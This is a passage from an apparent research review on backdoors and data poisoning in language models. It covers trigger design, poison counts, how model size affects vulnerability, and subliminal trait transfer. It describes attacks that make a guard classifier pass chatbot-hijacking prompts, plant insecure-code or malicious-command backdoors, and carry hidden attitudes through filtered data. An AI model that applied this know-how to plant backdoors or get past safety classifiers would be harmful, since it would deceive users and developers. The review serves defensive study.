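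A trigger's length also affects how often the planted behaviour appears without it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers that combine one to five ordinary words in three models. With one-word triggers, the models showed the planted behaviour on about 1% of unrelated requests, but with four or five words they did so on only 0.1%. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Qwen3-8B misbehaved without the trigger when the triggers were short medical phrases, even though the phrases were rare, but not when the triggers were longer and had more common parts. But the longer triggers had a distinctive format and position, which may have made them easier to recognise.

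These studies used the same trigger in training and testing, so they are closer to tests of Wang, Xian and colleagues' theory than of Flynn and colleagues'. Only evidence from images and artificial data supports the peak in success, the rise in clean accuracy with training strength and the advantage of low-variance directions. Researchers could test the advantage of low-variance directions on a language model by measuring how much its internal states vary in each direction on clean text, then comparing triggers that move them in directions of high and low variance. To test for the peak, they could train models on triggers of different lengths and test them all with the same short trigger.

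*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) changed the trigger after training, though for a different purpose. The trigger was a pair of words, and the test inserted other words between them that had not been there in training. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell as the gap grew, to 44% with 20 words in between. The model had therefore learned a looser trigger than the exact phrase.

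### How far a backdoor spreads

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested which inputs count as similar to the trigger. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Lelle's adapters made the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The attacker wanted hijacking attempts to pass as harmless when they began with the trigger. The trigger was a citation of one numbered document from a series of internet standards. The training set had 546 clean examples.

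After training, Lelle put 42 different openings in front of hijacking attempts. The table gives the percentage that passed as harmless, for one adapter at each poison count:

| Opening | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other documents in the series, same format | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| Documents in the series, no section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
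| Other standards, same format | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The backdoor spread to almost any citation of the same series, but not to citations of other standards with the same format, so the adapter mostly responded to the series name. It did not need the exact string, since changes in capitals and spacing had no effect with 50 poisoned examples. At 20 poisoned examples, before the attack worked reliably, other citations of the series were half as effective as the trigger, and at 50 they were almost as effective. More poison therefore made this backdoor less precise, and near-trigger accuracy would have fallen as the attack success rate rose.

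With the same data, a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned to respond to a different part of the trigger, the common word at the start of the citation, in the two of three runs where the attack worked well. Openings that began with this word worked 84% to 90% of the time, and other openings 6% to 10%. One of the random phrases also worked because its first word begins with the same token. The rarest part of a trigger is thus not always the part a model learns, and the trigger's direction depends on the model as well as on the text. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defences, also found unintended triggers in backdoored language models, and suggests that the internal representations of these triggers resemble combinations of those of the planted ones.

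Lelle tested a second trigger, which was twice as long as the citation but made of common words. Its effect did not spread to any of the other kinds of opening, and its average success rate at 25 poisoned examples was 79%, compared with 100% for the citation. The extra length did not make up for the common words here, so length alone is a poor measure of a trigger's strength.

Lelle gives three thresholds for the citation trigger, based on three runs at each count from 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The attack had a detectable effect from 15 examples, worked about half the time from 19 and more than 90% of the time from 23. Those thresholds are 2.7% to 4% of the training data. The lowest is uncertain because 10 examples had no effect and Lelle tested nothing between 10 and 15. The transition was also noisy, with average success falling from 79% at 21 examples to 69% at 22, where results varied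 widely between runs.

The thresholds apply to one task and one way of training. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model, but the attack reached 58% success with the same number on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Success also depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions the adapter can use to change each layer. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed about the same.

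## Why a model's size and way of learning matter

Five poisoned examples were enough to affect Lelle's larger model but not the smaller one. Other researchers have also found larger models easier to poison. This might explain why Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size, if larger models learn more from each document and so offset the dilution of the poison in their larger training sets. But models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, and some experiments found that size had no effect or that larger models were harder to poison.

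### Fine-tuning models of different sizes

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that model size had opposite effects on two attacks. They tested models from one family, with 770 million to 11 billion weights. The first attack made models classify any text containing a certain name as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, the model with 3 billion weights made this mistake more than twice as often as the one with 770 million. The error rate levelled off at 11 billion because the 3-billion model was already wrong nearly every time. The second attack made models fail at any task when the name appeared. The largest model's average score fell the least, by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

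Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) considered three models too few to establish a trend, so they tested 24 in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. The models came from eight open series and had 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, a second taught them a bias against a politician, and a third planted a backdoor that makes them write insecure code when the prompt mentions a later year. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

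They then fitted the scores to the logarithm of the number of weights, with a separate baseline for each series and each poison share. The results after five passes through the data were:

| Poison | Coefficient of log size | p-value | Extra score for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Bias against a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Backdoor in code | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

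(The last column assumes natural logarithms, which fit the spacing of the axes in the paper's plots.)

Larger models thus learned more of the harmful behaviour, but the effect is moderate and, for the backdoor, not statistically significant. Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor result suggestive but inconclusive. An extended version of the study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), reports no strong evidence that the trend weakens at lower poison shares. But the lowest nonzero share tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

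Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Answers to harmful requests scored higher if they were specific and convincing, and larger models generally write better answers. Subtracting the earlier score doesn't remove this advantage, because a model that refuses every request scores zero however capable it is. The same problem could affect *Thought-Transfer*, where larger reasoning models had both higher attack success and better benchmark results.

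One series, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend. After correcting for having singled it out because of its results, Bowen and colleagues put the probability that its larger models were less vulnerable at 96% for harmful answers, over 99% for political bias, and only 64% for the backdoor. They could not tell whether the larger models were unusually robust or the smaller ones unusually weak, though the smallest was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the trend toward greater vulnerability in larger models is significant after five passes for all three kinds of poison, but this result is less convincing because it leaves out the one series that contradicts the trend.

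Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, found no consistent pattern at all. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open ones, mostly with a poison share of 10%. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, in percent:

| Attack | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
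| Classify harmful requests as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Write negatively | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Write negatively about one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The Llama model with 8 billion weights was the easiest to poison with the first attack and by far the hardest with the second. The six models come from four developers, so the effects of size and training cannot be separated in the table. The three Llama models also show no steady trend with size, but they belong to different versions. Still, the results show that size is a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a particular model.

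### Models trained from scratch

Researchers who train their own models can vary the size while keeping the data the same. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes the best test of this kind. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with a poison share of 0.1%, and then went through the same clean training to become agents. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the smallest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string, the rates were much lower but still rose with size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. All these rates are averages over three training runs.

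The number and share of poisoned examples were the same for every model size, so neither can explain the increase. But the amount of training relative to size differed, from about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model to 25 for the largest. Attack success was low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models learned the backdoor better or kept it better. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training.

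*Agentic Backdoors* covers only a sevenfold range of model sizes. *Winter Soldier* (2025) studied poisoned pretraining data that never contains the behaviour it teaches, and found the same trend in models with between 135 million and 1.4 billion weights. The statistical evidence that a model had absorbed the poison was strongest in the largest model.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite after clean instruction tuning, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Pretraining with a poison share of 0.1% raised the preference for the attacker's company over its competitor by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points, with no trend across model sizes. After instruction tuning, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The remaining increase also shrank with model size for two other ways of writing the poison. Each score comes from only 60 comparisons, so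 its standard error is about 6 points, but the repeated pattern makes chance a less likely explanation.

Whether a larger model suffers more general degradation can depend on how much of its training data is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much random poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. The relative increase is roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison share and C and a are fitted numbers. Both fitted numbers rose with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a makes the damage shrink faster as the poison becomes rarer. To take invented values, suppose a small model has C = 2 and a = 0.8, and a large one has C = 4 and a = 1. At a poison share of 10%, perplexity rises by 40% in the large model and 32% in the small one. At 1%, it rises by 4% in the large model and 5% in the small one. C and a also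 drifted during training, so a comparison of model sizes depends on when the researchers make it.

### Learning from fewer examples

Wan et al. and Souly et al. both suggest that larger models are easier to poison because they are more sample-efficient: they learn as much from fewer examples. Developers normally want this efficiency, but it applies to poisoned examples too. In Wan et al.'s classification attack, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

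Quadrupling the clean data made little difference to how well the attack worked on the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights. If the near-constant count were due to larger models' sample efficiency offsetting dilution, adding clean data at a fixed model size should have weakened the attack. Two of the same runs also come close to testing size alone, because the smaller model with double its usual data trained on 24 billion tokens and the larger one with half its usual data trained on 20 billion. The same 250 documents worked about equally well on both. Dilution and model size may still have modest effects, but these results can be explained without them.

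The results of Graf and colleagues are better evidence for cancellation. They kept the share fixed and trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight, so larger models saw more poison. Some of their runs can be matched by the number of poisoned tokens instead. The table shows the rise in preference for the attacker's company before instruction tuning:

| Poisoned tokens, approximately | Smaller model | Larger model, with a tenth of the poison share |
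|---|---|---|
| 0.27 million | 9.5 points (65 million weights) | 11.1 points (709 million) |
| 0.56 million | 16.0 points (150 million) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion) |
| 2.7 million | 18.6 points (65 million) | 17.6 points (709 million) |
| 5.6 million | 20.1 points (150 million) | 18.7 points (1.3 billion) |

In three of the four pairs the results are close, even though the larger model saw roughly ten times as much clean text. This is surprising for a broad shift, because the larger model should also have seen more ordinary text about the two companies. Its greater sample efficiency could have offset the effect of that extra text. Or the clean text may have done little to counteract the poison in the first place, since the poison was written as a chat and Graf and colleagues tested the models in the same format. Each score is based on too few comparisons to distinguish between these explanations.

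### Spare capacity and differences in training

Larger models also have more room to store a backdoor alongside everything else, but small models have had enough, at least for simple behaviours. A model with 600 million weights learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents, and one with a billion weights reached 100% on a classification attack in *ToxScreen*. Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity also gives little reason to expect a gradual effect of size, because a backdoor becomes possible as soon as that capacity reaches one.

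Wan and colleagues describe two of their defences as reducing a model's effective capacity. Stopping the training of the 3-billion-parameter model after two passes instead of ten cut the attack's success from 92.8% to 21.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 4.5%. Dividing the learning rate by ten cut success to 29.9%, while accuracy fell by 8.0%. Neither defence changes the number of weights, so these results are stronger evidence about how quickly the model learns than about its capacity. Lelle's adapters are better evidence that capacity matters, because the same model learned the backdoor more reliably at higher ranks, though a higher rank may also have sped up learning.

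If larger models only learn faster, smaller ones should eventually catch up. In the harmful-answer experiment by Bowen and colleagues, the coefficient of log size rose from 0.037 after one pass through the data to 0.062 after two, and was still 0.063 after five. The gap did not close, which favours an explanation based on capacity or a lasting difference in ability. However, the learning rate fell to zero over those five passes, so the smaller models may have stopped learning before they could catch up.

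Differences in training could account for much of the rest. The larger and smaller models in a series may differ in their original data and safety training, and Bowen and colleagues could not control for this. They also used the same learning rate for every model, though it may suit some sizes better than others. This matters because the learning rate had a large effect in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

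A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, choose the best learning rate for each using only clean data, and keep adding poison until the attack's success rate stopped rising. If small models needed more poison but eventually reached the same success rate as large ones, sample efficiency would be the better explanation. If small models levelled off at a lower rate, the better explanation would be capacity.

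### A neuron that can learn its own feature

Models also differ in how they learn. A linear classifier reweights fixed features of its inputs, whereas a neural network can develop new features during training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much this ability helps an attacker in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

As in the model of Flynn and colleagues, the clean data form two bell-shaped clouds (a Gaussian mixture), here with averages μ and −μ and the same shape. The attacker takes a fraction r of the positive examples, moves them by av and relabels them negative, with a and v again the trigger's strength and direction. The training data then consist of three groups:

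| Group | Fraction of all the data | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive examples | (1 − r)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean negative examples | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned examples | r/2 | μ + av | −1 |

Since r is the poisoned fraction of one class, it is a relevant share. The poisoned share of all the data is half of r.

The learner is a single "quadratic neuron", which computes

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c

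and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. In the second, u·x measures how far the input lies along a direction u, called the feature, and b sets how strongly the neuron responds to the square of that distance. Training chooses w, b and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label in the training data, which for poisoned examples is the attacker's label.

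With fixed features, b is zero and only the linear part remains. Seddik and Seddik justify this by considering a feature fixed in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions, that direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the trigger, so the feature cannot detect the trigger and training gives it almost no weight. With feature learning, u points along the trigger, adjusted for how much the clean data vary in each direction. Seddik and Seddik set u to this value instead of training it. When they did train u with the other weights, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

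The poison's effect grows roughly with the square of the trigger's strength, a, when features are fixed, and with its fourth power when the feature is learned. With fixed features, the poisoned examples change w along the trigger direction by an amount roughly proportional to ra. A test input with the trigger lies a distance a along that direction, so its score falls roughly in proportion to ra². With a learned feature, the poison makes b negative by an amount proportional to ra². The squared feature of a test input with the trigger is about a², so the score falls roughly in proportion to ra⁴. These approximations hold for small effects, and both effects eventually level off.

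### A worked example

The full formulas need two more quantities. S is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either average, in units of the clean data's spread. T converts the trigger's strength into the same units. If the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes, measured in these units, the attack success rates are

fixed features: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × e/(e + 2)), with e = ra²T²

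learned feature: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × q/(q + 4)), with q = ra⁴T⁴

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. The formulas are exact in the limit where r goes to zero and a grows so that e or q stays fixed.

Suppose S is 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, T is 1, and the attacker wants a success rate of 90%. Since Φ(1.28) is 0.9, the fraction at the end of each formula has to be (1.5 + 1.28)/3.67, or about 0.76. This requires e = 6.29 with fixed features and q = 12.57 with a learned one. If r is 0.001, then

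fixed features: a = √(6.29/0.001) ≈ 79

learned feature: a = (12.57/0.001)^(1/4) ≈ 10.6

The learned feature lets the attacker use a trigger about seven times weaker, and the advantage grows as the poison becomes rarer. The highest possible success rate is 98.5% in both cases, and clean accuracy stays nearly the same.

The feature does not have to match the trigger perfectly. If its overlap is half the maximum, an approximate formula gives a required strength of about 21, much less than 79.

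Seddik and Seddik tested the predictions on artificial data and three standard image datasets, with r between 1% and 36%. As r rose, the required trigger strength fell at close to the predicted rates, r^(−1/2) for fixed features and r^(−1/4) for learned ones. But for the image datasets they drew the training points from bell curves with the same averages and variances as the images, so this is a weak test of how well the theory fits real data. They also trained a neural network in two ways, one that kept its features nearly fixed and one that let them change. When the features could change, a weaker trigger was enough at every value of r. None of the experiments used text.

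### Which directions are cheap

Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger is harder for the attacker to use in a direction where the clean data vary a lot, although they write the opposite. They define T as √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where the covariance matrix Σ records how much the clean data vary in each direction. If v lies along one of the matrix's main axes, T is 1 divided by the standard deviation in that direction. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, and therefore to the standard deviation.

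In the example with the learned feature, a standard deviation of 0.5 makes T equal to 2 and lowers the required strength from 10.6 to 5.3. A standard deviation of 2 raises the required strength to 21.2. Flynn and colleagues also found low-variance directions the most damaging. In the image experiments, Seddik and Seddik used the direction of greatest variance to represent a stealthy attacker, although by their formula this direction requires the strongest trigger.

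### Does feature learning explain the near-constant count?

Seddik and Seddik's formula does not support the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the dataset, although they present their result as a theoretical counterpart to it. The formula contains the poisoned fraction r but no number of examples, because the neuron trains on the whole distribution, as if the data were unlimited. If the trigger's strength stays the same, keeping q the same requires the same r. An attacker would therefore need twenty times as many poisoned examples in a dataset twenty times as large.

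The worked example shows what happens if the dataset grows twentyfold and the attacker adds nothing:

| | Fixed features | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength needed for 90% success before the growth | 79 | 10.6 |
| Success rate with the same trigger afterwards | 16% | 16% |
| Strength needed for 90% success afterwards | 355 | 22.4 |
| Increase in strength | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |

If the trigger stays the same, feature learning doesn't protect the attack from dilution, and success falls to 16% with or without it. Feature learning helps only an attacker who can strengthen the trigger, because it reduces how much stronger the trigger must be. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every dataset.

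The theory might still fit if larger models represented the same trigger more distinctly, which would act like an increase in strength. An increase of about 2.2 times would be enough for their 22-fold range of dataset sizes. But this would not explain the runs in which only the amount of data changed. For a fourfold increase in data at the same strength, the formula predicts a fall from 90% to 55%, and Souly and colleagues saw no comparable decline. The neuron also has no counterpart to a model's number of weights, so the theory cannot predict the effect of size without an added assumption like the one about triggers.

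A more complex feature would not solve the problem. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responded to the cube of the distance would have an effect proportional to ra⁶. The required strength would then grow even more slowly as the poison became rarer, but at a fixed strength the effect would still be proportional to r.

The theory explains why estimates based on linear classifiers can greatly exaggerate how conspicuous a trigger has to be when the poison is rare. It also allows for triggers that work when the poisoned share r is very small. As the variation of the clean data along the trigger approaches zero, T grows without limit and the required strength approaches zero for any given r, with or without feature learning. This is closer to the explanation based on how rarely the trigger occurs in clean data. The theory still gives no minimum number of poisoned examples, because with unlimited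 data even the smallest positive r means infinitely many of them.

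## How poison can teach behaviour it never states

Most poisoned examples demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, such as a German answer after the trigger. Some attacks work without any demonstration. Models have picked up preferences from lists of random numbers, learned responses that appear nowhere in their training data, and become broadly malicious after learning only to write unsafe code. The frequency model cannot explain these results, because it predicts a probability of zero when the planted continuation never follows the trigger in training (k = 0).

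### Learning to love owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model (the student) on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, although it had never seen the teacher's instruction. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but it mostly required the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

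Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this requirement. If the student has the same starting weights as the teacher, a small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. The reason is easiest to see in a derivation by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. Let Δ be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher. The teacher's scores for the possible next tokens then differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where J records how much each score responds to each adjustable number in the model. One gradient step towards the teacher's probabilities moves the student by

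step ≈ ηFΔ, where F is the average of JᵀΛJ

Here η is the learning rate, and Λ is the covariance matrix of the original model's choice of next token. The step goes towards the teacher if Δ·FΔ is positive. Δ·FΔ is the average of (JΔ)ᵀΛ(JΔ), which is the variance of the teacher's score changes across the tokens the model might choose. A variance cannot be negative, and the average is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher and the original model give the same probabilities on all the inputs. So if the teacher's preference for owls changes its number lists at all, training the student on them moves it towards the teacher. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the same lists can move it in an unrelated direction.

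The pull can be very weak, however. F magnifies the parts of Δ that matter for number lists and shrinks the rest, and a love of owls presumably matters little for number lists. If F multiplies some part of Δ by λ, the student has recovered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of that part after k steps. In this invented example, η is 0.05:

| Gradient steps | Part that matters for numbers (λ = 10) | Part that hardly matters (λ = 0.1) |
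|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on students that could learn only a single vector, which the model adds to its internal state. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists. Training only on the tokens the teacher picked, as in ordinary training text, worked much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists. Picking one token at random adds noise, and the many steps needed to recover the weak parts of Δ amplify it. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. With more lists, the error started rising later.

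An attacker can usually supply only text, not probabilities. If this explanation also holds for ordinary fine-tuning, the attacker needs many poisoned examples to average out the noise in a hidden signal, even though a few hundred already contain enough information about the trait. Consistent with this, new answers to the same 500 prompts helped the student model as much as answers to new prompts.

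### Adding up weak correlations

The theorem applies only to models with the same starting weights. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, proposed a more general explanation. They describe a model by the probability it gives to a response r, given a user's prompt p and a system prompt s, which is a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation. Their hypothesis, called log-linearity, is that

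log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r)

φ turns a system prompt into a vector, and ψ does the same for a prompt with its response. The vectors have around 10,000 dimensions, which is tiny compared with the number of possible texts. Earlier measurements on real models support the approximation, and its error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

Now let s be an instruction to love owls, let ∅ stand for no instruction, and define v = φ(s) − φ(∅). Then

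log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p, ∅) ≈ v·ψ(p, r)

The left side is positive if the instruction makes the response more likely. It must be positive on average for responses the teacher wrote under the instruction, unless the instruction makes no difference. A list of numbers from an owl-loving teacher therefore tends to have a small positive correlation with v, even though nobody could see anything about owls in it.

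Fine-tuning on n examples without a system prompt increases the sum of their log-probabilities, which is approximately φ(∅)·Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ). In lecture notes on this theory, Syla and Li (2026) state the further assumption that fine-tuning mostly changes φ(∅) rather than ψ. Under this assumption, φ(∅) moves in the direction of the sum of the ψ vectors. If that sum points partly along v, the student starts to behave as if it had received the instruction.

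Very weak correlations can add up to a strong effect. Suppose that each ψ has length 1, a component of 0.01 along v, and an otherwise random direction. The components along v add up to 0.01n, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a vector of length √n:

| Examples | Length along v | Length in all other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

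If this is right, a teacher doesn't have to write the data. Almost any large dataset should contain examples that correlate slightly with a given trait, and a subset of them should teach it. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on ordinary preference data. They selected the pairs of answers for which the instruction most increased a model's preference for the better answer, and removed any that were openly related to the trait. Students trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish although the data contained none, favoured a particular animal, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on such a selection strengthens the trait more than training on a random subset does.

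To explain this transfer, Syla and Li assume that ψ is similar in different models. If so, the owl experiment should also work across models, but it mostly doesn't. Perhaps ψ is similar across models for ordinary prose, which they all learned from similar text, but not for random numbers.

The theory also predicts the direction in which training moves the model, but not how far. φ(∅)·Σψ keeps growing as φ(∅) gets longer, so the formula does not determine where training stops or how strong the trait becomes. Doubling all the data doubles the sum, yet in the dose experiment by Draganov and colleagues, twice as much data with the same share of poison had no greater effect. Log-linearity can therefore explain why poison passes on a trait it never states, but it cannot be used to calculate how many examples an attacker would need.

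### Subliminal learning as a steering vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal state. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

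The researchers calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between the model's internal states with and without the instruction. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had the instruction. When they added the vector without the instruction, students acquired the preference. Fine-tuning had also shifted the student's internal state in a similar direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference but not all of it, so a single vector does not fully explain the effect.

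The theory predicts which traits can spread this way. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how far the teacher's vector could change the original model's favourite animal. The size of this change correlated with how often students acquired the preference from numbers (ρ = 0.75 for one model), and students acquired none of the four preferences that the vector could not produce. Students learned even random steering vectors, but these had no recognisable effect on their behaviour. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that one model similarly acquired a clear internal representation of a bias towards certain answer letters but did not choose those letters more often.

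The theory also suggests why numbers rarely carry a trait to a different model. A steering vector has some effects that depend on its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and others that are specific to the model. Filtering removes text that reveals the meaning, so only the model-specific effects remain in the numbers. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector helped it predict numbers it had written under the corresponding instruction. But steering OLMo with its vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen.

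*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation. In its experiments, students that could learn only a steering vector picked up the trait from a steered teacher's data, but not reliably from the data of a teacher given an instruction. An instruction may therefore do something that a fixed vector cannot copy. Chen and colleagues steered all their teachers, so their results may not hold for teachers given an instruction.

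### A fragile effect

Only a small part of each number list seems to matter. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues trace the effect to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. These make up roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

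The situation in which the student later answers questions matters even more. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with one of two system prompts or none, and then asked for their favourite animal. The two prompts told the model that it was Qwen or that it was ChatGPT. The table shows how often the students' answers contained "wolf", for adapters of rank 32:

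| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The system prompt acted as an unplanned trigger. In the Qwen case, most of the effect remained when Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and it disappeared when they switched the adapter on for everything except that word. An attacker who wanted to use subliminal learning would therefore need to know, or guess, the system prompt the developer will use.

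The preference appears at every LoRA rank when the learning rate suits the rank and there is enough data. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, also produces it but needs far more examples. Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both found no effect with full fine-tuning, but their results depend on the training settings. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA adapters because it was absent with full fine-tuning and strongest at intermediate ranks. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) also matters. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students trained with plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as the others but did not acquire the preference. Students trained with Adam, a common optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, did acquire it. Blank and colleagues suggest that without this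 scaling, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal.

### Phantom Transfer crosses between model families

The attack by Draganov and colleagues, called Phantom Transfer, has no such need for related models. A teacher with an instruction to favour some subject writes the poisoned answers, which never openly mention that subject. Answers written by Google's Gemma-3 changed the attitudes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-2. Draganov and colleagues later added three more students, each trained on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3, and measured how often they named the target as their favourite:

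| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The same students named the targets 0% of the time after training on clean data. The newer Gemma model, from the teacher's own family, had by far the lowest score for Reagan, so a close relationship between teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. Neither the theorem about shared starting weights nor vectors whose effects are specific to one model can explain these results.

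The effect survived every kind of data filtering that Draganov and colleagues tried. They think models learn in pretraining to associate certain patterns of wording with particular subjects, and the attitude could pass between model families through these patterns. For example, somebody who admires a certain leader may prefer certain phrases even when writing about lunch, and any model that has read enough of the same text could learn this link. This also fits the stronger effect of open-ended requests, since the teacher model has more choice of words in a story than in a sum. But nobody has identified which patterns carry the attitude.

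The explanation resembles log-linearity, with ψ similar across models for ordinary prose. It would be more convincing if it predicted which targets work. Draganov and colleagues made a dataset for each of 30 public figures and trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights on each one. Most effects were positive, but they varied widely between figures. The effect tended to be larger for figures the model already favoured, though only weakly in the largest model.

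Part of the unevenness could come from the measurement. Suppose the poison adds 3 to the log-odds of naming a figure. If the model previously named the figure 1% of the time, it would now do so 17% of the time. If it previously did so 0.01% of the time, it would now do so 0.2% of the time, and a test with 50 questions would probably miss the change. Equal shifts in log-odds could therefore produce very unequal changes in how often the model names each figure. The weak trend in the largest model suggests that measurement is not the only reason for the unevenness.

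Steering vectors transmitted attitudes poorly. Draganov and colleagues calculated a vector for each attitude from a small Gemma-3 model, added it while generating 10,000 answers, and did not filter the results. Many answers openly praised the target, yet the students trained on them, a larger Gemma-3 model and OLMo-2, usually named it or something close to it less than 20% of the time. Blank and colleagues could reply that the vector's peculiar effects had no reason to transfer to different models, but that doesn't explain why the open praise failed to transfer. Draganov and colleagues find the result confusing, and it is a problem for any theory that more visible signals are stronger.

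### Poison that imitates a missing example

Subliminal learning uses whatever signal a teacher happens to leave in its text. *Winter Soldier* describes a more deliberate method, in which the attacker chooses a response that the model should give to a secret prompt, then designs other text to teach the model that response. The prompt and response can be arbitrary. In the experiments, both were random strings of tokens, and the poison shared no sequence of tokens with either.

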